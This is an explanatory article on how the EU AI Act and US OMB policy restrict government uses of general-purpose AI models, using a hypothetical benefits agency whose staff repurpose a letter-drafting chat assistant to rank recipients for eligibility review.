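# Use-based restrictions on general-purpose AI models that governments repurpose after buying them

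## How governments restrict AI by use, and what a general-purpose model changes

A use restriction on artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule that forbids certain uses of an AI system or sets conditions on them, rather than restricting the technology itself. It may appear in a statute, in a government's instructions to its own agencies, or in a contract. Governments control most of their own AI this way. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans certain practices and attaches duties to "high-risk" uses. In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires civilian agencies to apply safeguards to uses it classes as "high-impact". US military buyers also agree on use limits in their contracts.

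Much of the use-based approach developed around software built for one job, such as scoring loan applications. Agencies now also buy general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and which companies build into many products. The large language models behind chat assistants are an example. When an agency buys one, nobody knows most of the uses its staff will find for it. Staff repurpose the model if they later put it to a use that no one assessed at the time of purchase, and the restriction then has to address the new use.

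### Model, system and use case

In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency buys a chat assistant to help its staff draft letters faster. A year later, one team starts pasting case files into the assistant and asks it to rank the recipients whose eligibility the agency should re-examine. The software has not changed, and nobody has signed a new contract.

Whether anything has changed depends on whether one looks at the model or the system built on it. The model is the trained component. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act describes a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Recital 100 classes the result as a general-purpose AI system if it can still serve a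 variety of purposes. The agency's chat assistant is one. A tool that used the same model but only let staff translate forms presumably would not be.

A use case is a particular task, in a particular setting, for which an agency uses a system. After a year, the invented agency has the same model and system but two use cases instead of one, and they differ a good deal in how much they can harm someone. A clumsy letter means a phone call for the recipient, but a bad ranking can put someone's income under review.

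The AI Act splits responsibility between a provider, which puts a system on the market or into service under its own name, and a deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, so a caseworker's unusual request does not change it.

### Three kinds of restriction

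A prohibition forbids a particular use. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), for example, amended the AI Act in July 2026 to ban AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images of people who have not consented. Providers may not release a system meant to generate such material, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly generates it and lacks adequate safeguards. For deployers, the ban depends only on purpose, so the same software can be used lawfully in one office and unlawfully in another. A deployer breaks the rule by using a lawful image generator to make such material, but not by using a poorly safeguarded one for an innocent purpose.

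An impact designation is an official finding that a use is serious enough to need extra safeguards. It permits the use but attaches conditions. Examples are "high-risk" in the EU and "high-impact" in US civilian agencies. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traces the American version through two OMB memos, one from March 2024 under President Biden and its replacement from April 2025 under President Trump. Both define serious uses by their effects, list some uses that officials must presume to be serious, and direct agencies that do not meet the minimum safeguards to stop using the system until they do. Friedler worked on the 2024 memo, so the paper is not a disinterested source when it stresses how much of that memo survived, but both memos contain the requirement to comply or stop.

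A contract term binds only the parties who sign the contract. It can come from the buyer or from the supplier's usage policy, which lists the uses the supplier forbids or limits. Some defence contracts include an "any lawful use" term, which lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, even one the usage policy forbids. Contract terms can also extend a designation's duties to the supplier. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the memo that governs how US civilian agencies buy AI, requires contracts to ensure compliance with the safeguards for high-impact uses.

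### Why the rules name uses, and what they take for granted

The argument for restricting AI by use is that the same tool can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, treat this variety as a core difficulty in regulating AI, and one that general-purpose models make worse. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) make the argument in most detail in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. One model can help screen job applicants, which raises worries about discrimination; write children's stories, which may be unsuitable for children; draft legal documents, which may contain invented facts or expose clients' secrets; and produce code, which may have security holes. A rule for the model itself would have to leave out the details that make each use worrying. It would have to rely on technical features,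 such as the computing power used in training, which are easy to measure but poor indicators of harm.

The same reasoning explains why US policy can cover very simple software, since coverage depends on the decision the software informs. Friedler and Selbst point out that under the OMB memos no system is too simple to count as AI, and that a basic statistical formula for flagging veterans at medical risk is in scope.

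A rule based on listed uses works well if somebody knows the use, can name it and can assess it before it starts. This is usually the case with software built for one task. Wang and colleagues describe how developers test such a system by holding back some data with known outcomes, running the system on it and counting the errors. The test has an obvious target, covers a bounded range of inputs, and gives the same result when someone else repeats it. The developer and the customer both know what the system is for, so they can foresee most of the harm it might do.

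General-purpose models make use-based restrictions harder to apply. They have no single task to test, so evaluators measure broad abilities such as reasoning, and scores on those tests are often weak predictors of performance in a real office. Prompts and later adjustments also change how the model behaves, even on what looks like the same task. An agency could read every published test result for its letter-drafting assistant and still not know how well the assistant ranks benefit recipients.

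For government buyers, the more serious change may be how little work a new use takes. Wang and colleagues note that a task-specific model usually needs rebuilding from scratch before it can do a different job. Rebuilding takes a budget, a project and probably a contract, and each gives someone a chance to ask what the system is for. A chat assistant needs only a new paragraph of instructions. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) also notes that public bodies can bring general-purpose systems into their work without specialist engineers, but have limited control over how the systems behave. Involving engineers made a new use hard to miss, though it was never meant as a safeguard.

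Scholars of technology law called this drift "function creep" before chat assistants arrived. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative", and therefore disputable, change in what a data-processing system is properly there to do. According to Koops, creep differs from ordinary innovation because people have not sufficiently acknowledged that the change needs discussion. On this definition, the benefits team might be innovating if it had announced its plan and argued for it. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a study of AI in a field close to the invented agency's, likewise stresses that creep happens without an explicit decision, which makes it hard to detect or control.

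Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, objects that the concept of function creep treats repurposing as a deviation when it is the normal condition. Developers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, so Kornweitz sees the belief that careful design can hold a system to its purpose as part of the problem. Kornweitz was writing about tools such as face recognition, and the objection applies more strongly to a product sold on its ability to do almost anything. It is weaker against Koops's remedy of regularly reviewing what a system does and making its users justify any change, because there is more reason to review if creep is normal.

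### Regulating uses or regulating models

If uses are this hard to pin down, one might prefer to regulate the model. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) describes policymakers' growing interest in regulating AI as a technology as well as in its applications, and examines what law can do about the broader risks. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, questions use-based rules more directly, arguing that regulators need a way to spot harmful new uses and perhaps powers to act quickly once they do. Governments that restrict their own agencies' uses of AI are also policing themselves, and the survey identifies governments as the likely perpetrators of some misuses, such as military use and censorship.

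Wang and colleagues accept model-level rules only as a last resort, when rules about uses are impractical, when the risk is severe, plausible and traceable to the technology, and when the benefits outweigh the harms. As a warning, they cite European law on genetically modified crops, which targeted one laboratory technique. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which also alter a plant's genes but fell outside the rule.

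For repurposing inside an agency, Wang and colleagues are more persuasive about what a rule should target, because no threshold of size or computing power distinguishes drafting a letter from ranking the people who receive it. But the survey's question about spotting new uses remains, since regulators may never learn of a use even when a rule covers it. The EU has both kinds of rule, for uses and for models. The AI Act gives the makers of general-purpose models their own duties, though such models were not in the first draft, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal note on the Act.

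### The life of a purchase

The difficulty is easiest to see by following an agency's software purchase in order. The OMB purchasing memo describes most of the steps for a US civilian agency, and the hypothetical benefits agency can follow them.

The process starts with a need. Officials must identify the system's "reasonably foreseeable use cases" and, as far as practicable, make an initial finding on whether any is likely to be high-impact. This is awkward for a chat assistant because almost any office task is foreseeable in some sense. An official can list everything, which helps nobody, or list only the letters.

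The memo also addresses future uses. Where practicable, the agency must tell bidders if a high-impact use is planned or reasonably likely during the contract's life. The contract must let the agency check performance and risks regularly, for instance every quarter. Officials should also consider requiring the supplier to give notice before it adds new AI features. In the invented case, however, the customer puts the model to a new use without the supplier adding any features.

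An official must then grant a security authorisation before the system goes live. That decision is about the information system and protecting its data. It might limit what kinds of data staff may enter, and the pasted case files might break that limit, but nobody at this step considers whether a machine should rank benefit recipients.

The agency then deploys the model. Safeguards for high-impact uses must be in place before use begins, but they do not apply here because the agency has recorded the model as a letter-drafting tool. Staff get accounts and use it to write letters.

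The new use begins when a caseworker types a different sort of request. None of the earlier steps is repeated, because each is triggered by a purchase or a launch. The duties may well still apply. Ranking people for an eligibility review plausibly has a significant effect on their access to government support, though the agency could reply that a person still makes each decision. Either way, the people responsible for deciding whether the effect is significant don't know that the question has come up.

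The agency will discover the ranking later, if at all. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to inventory all their AI use cases, including those that run on AI embedded in other software. The ranking will appear in the inventory only if the team realises that it has created a use case and tells whoever compiles the list. Otherwise, the agency may learn of it from an audit, a complaint or a recipient's lawyer.

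### Four questions for any regime

A government can put a model to a new use before that use is discovered, which suggests four questions to ask about any use restrictions, whether in EU law, a civilian agency's rules or a defence contract.

A purchase, a launch, a change to the software or a change of purpose could trigger the rule. In the benefits agency, only the last of these has occurred.

The agency, the supplier or an outside regulator could decide whether the trigger has occurred. An agency that finds its own use to be high-impact creates more work for itself, which is a reason not to rely on its finding alone.

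The caseworker can see how the model is being used, and the team's manager probably can too. The supplier may be able to if requests pass through its servers and the contract allows it to inspect them. A regulator usually sees only what someone reports.

An order to cease use, termination of the contract, or a technical block on the request can stop a restricted use. The order and the termination come only after someone has noticed the use and decided to act. A technical block can stop the first request, but only if someone foresaw the use well enough to build the block.

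## The EU's prohibited and high-risk uses when a system's purpose changes

The AI Act does not regulate repurposing as such, but a new use of an existing system matters if Article 5 bans it or Annex III lists it as high-risk. A ban applies to the use itself, so it binds an agency from the first request that violates it. High-risk duties instead follow from a classification that the supplier makes before selling the system. The Act is much less clear about who must reopen that classification if staff start a high-risk use a year later.

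### Prohibited practices

Article 5 bans AI systems that manipulate people covertly, or exploit their age, disability or social situation, in ways likely to cause significant harm. It bans social scoring, which means rating people over time on their behaviour or personal characteristics and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did. It also bans predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits, building face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping, inferring emotions at work or in schools (with medical and safety exceptions), and using biometric data to deduce traits such as race or religion. Police may not use live remote biometric identification, such as face recognition on street cameras, in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding abduction victims and preventing an imminent terrorist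 attack. The remaining prohibitions are the 2026 bans on sexual imagery.

The wording of the bans varies. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current Act, shows that the ban on social scoring covers selling such a system, putting it into service and using it. For emotion inference, the Act bans putting a system into service "for this specific purpose", so it does not cover a supplier whose general-purpose system could infer emotions but was not supplied for that. The police ban covers only use. Since every ban covers use, an agency that bought software for a harmless purpose breaches the Act once it starts a banned use, whatever the supplier intended.

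The benefits team could easily end up using the model in a prohibited way. If caseworkers pasted in recipients' social media posts and used the resulting score to cut their housing support, that would closely resemble social scoring. Ranking recipients by likelihood of fraud could fall under the ban on crime prediction, at least where the fraud is a criminal offence and the ranking is based only on a profile. Predictions of administrative offences fall outside the ban, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025).

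Those guidelines apply the bans to general-purpose systems as well as single-purpose ones. Deployers must not use any system in a banned way, or bypass a supplier's safeguards to do so. Suppliers are also responsible if they release a system that is reasonably likely to behave in a banned way or that customers are reasonably likely to use directly for a banned practice. The Commission expects suppliers to rule out banned practices in their terms of use. Those terms alone would not protect a supplier, because the Commission also expects effective and verifiable safeguards, as far as the misuse is foreseeable and the safeguards are feasible and proportionate. The guidelines are not binding, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that they do not cover the bans added in 2026.

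A few of these uses need outside approval in advance. Before police use live face recognition, a judge or an independent administrative authority must authorise it. In an emergency the police may start first, but they must apply within 24 hours, and if the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. Authorities enforce the other bans only after a breach, if at all. The Future of Privacy Forum found in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that no authority had announced any action about a year after the bans took effect, and that member states had scattered the powers among several bodies. The European Commission explained in a review of the two lists that the enforcement rules would apply only from August 2026 and that countries were still designating their authorities. Article 99 also lets each member state decide how far to fine its own public bodies.

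### The high-risk list and its exemption

Article 6 gives two routes to high-risk status. One is for products that already need an outside safety check under EU law, where the AI is the product or one of its safety components. The other is Annex III, which matters more for office software. It lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add to it, but a harmful use carries no high-risk duties under this route until it is listed.

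Point 5(a) of the annex covers systems meant for public authorities to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Ranking recipients for an eligibility review seems a clear case. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, gives the similar example of a tool that flags sickness-benefit applications for a caseworker to investigate. The Commission treats it as high-risk because the flag determines who faces scrutiny, delay or refusal. The Commission also considers human involvement irrelevant to whether a use is on the list, so the agency could not avoid the classification by arguing that a person still makes each decision. Tax remission does not count as a benefit, however, so a tax office that ranked hardship applicants with the same assistant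 would fall outside point 5(a).

A system with a listed use can still escape under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. The provider must show that the system is meant for one of four roles:

- performing a narrow procedural task;
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
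- preparing for an assessment that someone else will make.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things like their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database.

The agency's ranking does not qualify for the exemption from high-risk status because the Commission does not accept scoring or ranking as a narrow procedural task. Sorting named recipients by how doubtful their eligibility looks is also profiling under any ordinary reading of the definition, which rules out the exemption.

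With other requests, the classification changes from one prompt to the next. In the Commission's examples, a chatbot that tells a caseworker how old a claimant is qualifies for the exemption, while one that answers legal questions about the same claimant's eligibility is high-risk. Translating applications is exempt, and so is summarising medical reports if the caseworker must review the relevant information before deciding. A caseworker could use one general-purpose assistant for all of these tasks in an afternoon, but the examples assume that someone decided beforehand which of them the system was for.

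### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Under Article 3 of the EU AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its supplier specifies in its materials, including its public statements. The purpose also covers the setting and conditions in which the supplier means people to use the system. The definition does not include the buyer's plans.

Article 3 separately defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use of a system in a way that is "not in accordance with its intended purpose" but that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The provider of a high-risk system must plan for such misuse in its risk management. Under the text of the Act, though, foreseeable misuse does not make an ordinary system high-risk. The Commission's draft states that the provider assesses the intended use before sale, and that a system whose intended purpose includes no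 listed use cannot be high-risk under Annex III. If a supplier described its product only as a letter-writing aid, the product would therefore be an ordinary system, even if everyone in the trade expected caseworkers to paste in case files.

### Whether a usage policy can exclude high-risk uses

Suppliers usually advertise chat assistants for almost any office task, and some add a usage policy that forbids high-risk uses. The main dispute over disclaimers in EU law is whether such a policy is enough to keep a system from being high-risk. In paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, the European Commission takes the position that if the supplier's materials present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. This applies in particular where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.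 Excluding a use in the terms of service does not help a supplier whose examples or product positioning promote it.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the paragraph as creating a presumption that widely marketed multi-purpose systems are high-risk, and warns that it may be hard to rebut. Many suppliers advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions, all of which relate to areas listed in Annex III. On this reading, a supplier would be selling a high-risk system if its policy banned eligibility decisions but its sales staff showed benefits offices how to sort claims.

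The Commission has a good argument where the supplier advertises the use, because the definition of intended purpose expressly includes promotional material. Otherwise a company could market a product for every use and disclaim the restricted ones in small print. The argument is weaker where the supplier has only called its product versatile. The Act ties intended purpose to what the provider specifies, and it is not clear that a supplier specifies a use by failing to exclude it. Paragraph 12 also counts foreseeability towards intention, which blurs the line the draft draws two paragraphs earlier between intended purpose and foreseeable misuse.

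This point is unsettled. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports in its guide *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) that consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026, with final adoption planned for the end of the year.

Even if the Commission's reading prevails, a supplier can satisfy it with documents. The draft requires clear, concrete and coherent limits across all materials, but it does not require the assistant to refuse high-risk requests. An assistant whose materials exclude eligibility decisions could still rank recipients when a caseworker asks. The Commission does expect technical safeguards against banned practices.

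### Who becomes the provider when the purpose changes

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The rule on changed purposes expressly includes general-purpose AI systems. If that rule applies to the benefits agency, the agency becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the company that sold the assistant is no longer the provider of that specific system.

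The rule may not apply, because the supplier's own statements define the intended purpose and it is unclear how a customer could modify it. On a broad reading, the customer modifies it by using the system for something else. On a narrow reading, the customer has to do something more formal, such as issuing new instructions to staff or configuring the assistant as an eligibility tool, and a caseworker who merely types an unusual request has misused an ordinary system. The broad reading makes better sense of an article that names deployers among those it covers, and recipients suffer the same harm whether or not the change was formal. But it would also turn a public body into a provider because of one employee's prompt, which seems disproportionate.

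The Commission's draft on classification warns deployers about the rule but doesn't resolve the question. The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists separate guidance on Article 25 and on substantial modification among the documents still to come. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a policy paper on the same two subjects, stresses that any workable reading must start from the fact that AI systems change often.

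If a benefits office counts as the provider, it takes on heavy duties. It must manage risks, govern the data behind the system, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, test for accuracy, and put the system through a formal conformity assessment before use. It has to do this while knowing almost nothing about how the supplier trained the model.

Article 25 partly addresses this by requiring the original provider to help. The 2026 amendments, known as the digital omnibus, define that help as technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing and validation. The provider owes none of it if it has clearly specified that its system is "not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". The same paperwork that keeps the assistant out of the high-risk class can therefore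 also release the provider from helping an agency that repurposes it for a high-risk use.

The agency's position therefore depends on what its supplier wrote before the sale. If the supplier described only letter-drafting and did not mention high-risk changes, an agency that changed the purpose would become the provider and could demand the documents and the access. If the supplier had clearly excluded high-risk uses and changes everywhere, the agency would still become the provider but would get no help. It would then probably have to stop the ranking or buy a tool whose supplier takes responsibility for that use.

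An agency that repurposes an AI system could also argue that the supplier must still give it information and technical access. A separate paragraph of Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement on both with whoever supplies the AI system, model or components in it, and the supplier's opt-out does not mention that paragraph. However, a supplier that forbade the use has little reason to sign such an agreement.

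If the supplier had advertised the assistant for all uses and excluded none, the Commission's draft would make the assistant high-risk from the start. The supplier would remain the provider and would have had to put all the safeguards in place before the sale, while the agency would have a deployer's lighter duties. But the rule on changed purposes covers a system that "has not been classified as high-risk", and a supplier that got the law wrong will not have classified it that way. The supplier could therefore argue that the agency became the provider, though that would reward the supplier for its own mistake.

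### What public deployers must do

Article 26 requires a public body that deploys a high-risk system to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The body must tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices products under the Act.

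Article 26(8) is the strictest provision for repurposed systems. It bars a public authority from using a high-risk system that the authority finds is missing from the EU database. An assistant sold as an ordinary office tool would normally not be listed, so an agency that recognised that using it for ranking was high-risk would have to stop doing so.

Article 27 also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. The public body must describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, which groups the use is likely to affect, the specific risks to them, the human oversight, and what it will do if the risks materialise. It sends the results to the market surveillance authority and updates them if the facts change. Article 49 requires public authorities to register their use of most Annex III systems in the EU database. The public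 can in principle read most entries, such as one for a benefits ranking, but entries for law enforcement, including police rankings, and for migration and border control go into a restricted section.

All these duties, including the duty to follow the instructions, apply only to high-risk systems. While the assistant was an ordinary system, Article 26 therefore did not require the benefits agency to use it only for letters. When a public body departs from an ordinary system's instructions, the Act's high-risk duties apply only if the new use is itself high-risk.

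### Military, defence and national security uses

Article 2(3) exempts AI systems from the AI Act "where and in so far" as they are sold, deployed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption covers both ministries and private contractors.

The exclusion depends on a system's purpose, so a change of purpose can end it. According to Recital 24, in the Act's preamble, the Act applies if someone uses a military or national security system for other purposes, such as humanitarian work or law enforcement, even temporarily. The body using the system for the new purpose should then bring it into compliance. Conversely, if an intelligence service uses an assistant sold to civilian offices purely for national security, that use falls outside the Act.

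If a defence ministry lends an analysis assistant to the police, who use it to profile suspects in a criminal investigation, the police now have a high-risk system, because Annex III lists this kind of profiling. The Act did not cover the assistant's defence use, so the supplier never had to prepare documentation and no one registered it. The police have to reconstruct what a civilian supplier would already have prepared. A recital helps courts interpret the law but creates no duty by itself, so any duty to do this would have to come from the articles on providers and deployers, which raise the same doubts about who changed what.

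The Commission's draft treats a system meant for both police and intelligence services as high-risk, though only the police have a deployer's duties. The Act also covers an intelligence service when it investigates crimes, if the use is on the Act's list. A supplier that sells one general-purpose assistant across government therefore cannot exempt the whole product from the Act by also selling it to defence customers.

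### When the rules apply

The digital omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Commission had proposed tying the high-risk rules to the availability of technical standards and guidance, but according to CERRE, the legislators chose fixed dates. The dates below come from the Slovenian regulator AKOS's notice *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, the Council of the EU's announcement *Artificial Intelligence*, and the Commission's draft guidelines.

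| Rules | Apply from | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| Original Article 5 bans | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Bans on sexual imagery | 2 December 2026 | new in 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk products and safety components | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |
| Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest | unchanged |

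In December 2026, then, a benefits agency that uses a chat assistant to rank recipients does not break the Act's high-risk rules, because those rules do not yet apply. The Act's bans and other laws, notably on data protection, do apply.

The rule for older systems could further delay the high-risk obligations. Article 111 exempts high-risk systems already on the market before a cut-off date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, and gives those meant for public authorities until August 2030 to comply. The Commission's draft still gives the cut-off as 2 August 2026. Using a chat assistant for a new purpose does not change its design, so an agency with an old assistant could claim the extra years. The better view is probably that an agency that becomes a provider puts a new high-risk system into service when the new use begins, so it cannot rely on the assistant's age. The draft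 does not address this question.

### Where the rules depend on the agency noticing

Suppose the high-risk rules already applied to the benefits agency. The caseworker knows that she asked the assistant to rank people, but probably does not know that this is a listed high-risk use. The official in charge of AI compliance knows the list but does not know about the ranking. Until they share what they know, nobody checks the database, writes an impact assessment, registers the use or tells the recipients. If the agency has become the provider, it must now assess the system's classification itself, which it can do only if it realises that the purpose has changed.

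The Act does not require anyone to periodically review how staff use a system that nobody has classified as high-risk. The closest provision is Article 4, on AI literacy, which could help a caseworker recognise a sensitive use. The omnibus weakened this article, which used to require organisations to ensure, as best they could, that staff had sufficient AI literacy. Organisations now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but are expressly not required to guarantee any particular level.

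Outsiders would have difficulty filling the gap. The supplier may see the requests if it hosts the assistant, but the Act's monitoring duties fall on providers of high-risk systems, and the system it sold was not high-risk. A market surveillance authority can investigate a supplier's classification and penalise a supplier that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. But if the supplier's documents consistently excluded eligibility decisions, its classification was correct at the time. The authority would then have to look at the agency, and nothing in the database would prompt it to.

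Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output the right to an explanation of the system's role. But a recipient who gets a review letter has to suspect that software chose her before she can ask for one. By the time she does, the logs may be gone, because an agency that does not know its system is high-risk has no reason under Article 26 to keep them.

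## The EU's duties on the makers of general-purpose models

The AI Act also regulates general-purpose models directly. Articles 51 to 55 place duties on a model's provider, the company that puts it on the EU market, and these duties apply whether or not anyone notices a new use. The provider owes the same documents whether its customers draft letters or rank benefit recipients. Lawmakers wrote the duties mainly to help companies that build on a model they did not train, and to contain models powerful enough to cause harm on a very large scale, so the duties do not make a model safe for every use. It therefore still matters that an agency can begin a high-risk use without realising it.

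### What every maker owes

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published that July, explain which models count as general-purpose. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model with about a billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, would typically exceed that threshold. Specialised models, such as those for transcription or weather forecasting, do not count even if they exceed it.

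Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, the main provision, currently requires the maker to document how it trained and tested the model and to give that documentation to the authorities on request. The maker must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, but these two duties have little to do with repurposing.

The information that the maker owes to companies building systems on the model is more useful to a buyer. It must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the tasks the maker intends the model to perform, the kinds of system it can go into, and the usage policy. However, Article 53 does not require the maker to enforce the policy or prescribe what it must forbid.

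Under Article 53, the maker owes this information to "providers of AI systems who intend to integrate" the model, which leaves out an agency that only uses a finished assistant. An agency that has become a provider by changing the assistant's purpose could argue that it qualifies. Article 25 lets the assistant's supplier refuse to help if the supplier clearly ruled out high-risk changes, but Article 53 has no such opt-out. The maker could answer that the agency is not integrating anything, because someone else built the model into the assistant before the sale, and the text supports either reading.

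Makers of free and open-source models do not have to supply the documentation unless the model carries systemic risk. An agency that downloads such a model and runs it on its own servers may have no supplier to ask for it. Makers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Models with systemic risk

Article 51 creates a stricter class for models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the number used to classify a model as general-purpose. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. A maker must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or reasonably foreseeing that it will. It may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but its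 duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

Under Article 55, makers of these models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model makers.

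According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the risks that Article 55 covers include cyberattacks, manipulation of people, AI that escapes human control, incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and threats to fundamental rights.

One welfare office's unfair ranking of benefit recipients is not a systemic risk under the Act, though it might seem to fall under the last of these, because it is neither specific to high-impact capabilities nor able to spread at scale. The case for systemic risk would be stronger if hundreds of offices used the same model and it disadvantaged the same group in all of them. Even then, the maker could reply that a much weaker model would have produced the same rankings.

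### Modifying a model and using it for something new

A customer can change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on additional data. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not settle who is then responsible, so the Commission's guidelines try to. Under the guidelines, the customer becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* adds that a customer who does not know the original figure can instead use a third of the relevant threshold, which is 10²³ floating-point operations for an ordinary model and 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk.

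Suppose the benefits agency fine-tunes a model of 100 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, or word fragments, from old case files. A common approximation allows six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁸ = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations

If the original training took 10²⁵ operations, the agency would have to use more than 3.3 × 10²⁴, about 55,000 times as much. No benefits agency is likely to come near that. An agency that exceeded the threshold would have to document only its own modification, unless the model carried systemic risk, in which case it would take on all the duties that apply to such models.

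The one-third threshold is only an indicator, so a smaller modification could in principle count. But the underlying test concerns the model's general abilities. Fine-tuning on past decisions might greatly change how the model judges claimants, and reproduce old prejudices, while leaving its generality and capabilities largely unchanged. The model rules can therefore cover modifications, but they will seldom cover those made by an agency.

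Repurposing a model without modifying it is even further outside the scope of these duties. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* distinguishes organisations that modify a model from those that integrate one into their own system, which are unlikely to owe any of the model duties. The benefits team did neither. Its caseworker typed a new request, which used no training compute and left the model unchanged, so the maker's documentation is still accurate and needs no update.

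Large-scale harm is an exception. Article 55 requires a maker to assess and reduce systemic risk throughout a model's life, so the maker would have to respond if customers found that a released model was unexpectedly good at breaking into computer networks, even though the model had not changed.

### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of the detail that Articles 53 and 55 leave out. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories to that chapter promise to write a safety framework, decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and report to the AI Office on each such model.

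Signatories to the code must always analyse four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The code suggests safeguards such as filtering requests and answers, training the model to refuse some requests, and releasing it in stages. After release, signatories must gather information about the model's capabilities and effects. Suggested methods include reporting channels for users, privacy-preserving analysis of logs, and collecting information about breaches of the model's use restrictions. Signatories must also monitor the model in any of their own products that run on it.

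This monitoring might detect a benefits office that ranked claimants in breach of the usage policy. But the monitoring exists to assess systemic risk. A signatory that found the ranking would meet its commitment under the code by noting that the case had no bearing on systemic risk and taking no further action.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were on the first list of signatories to the code of practice in August 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported. Signing is voluntary and creates no presumption that a company complies with the Act. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, still have the same duties, but they must prove compliance some other way and can expect closer scrutiny.

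### Systems that could serve a high-risk purpose

The European Commission's *Article 75*, as amended in 2026, covers general-purpose systems that deployers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose. If national market surveillance authorities have sufficient reason to think such a system breaks the AI Act, they must evaluate it together with the AI Office.

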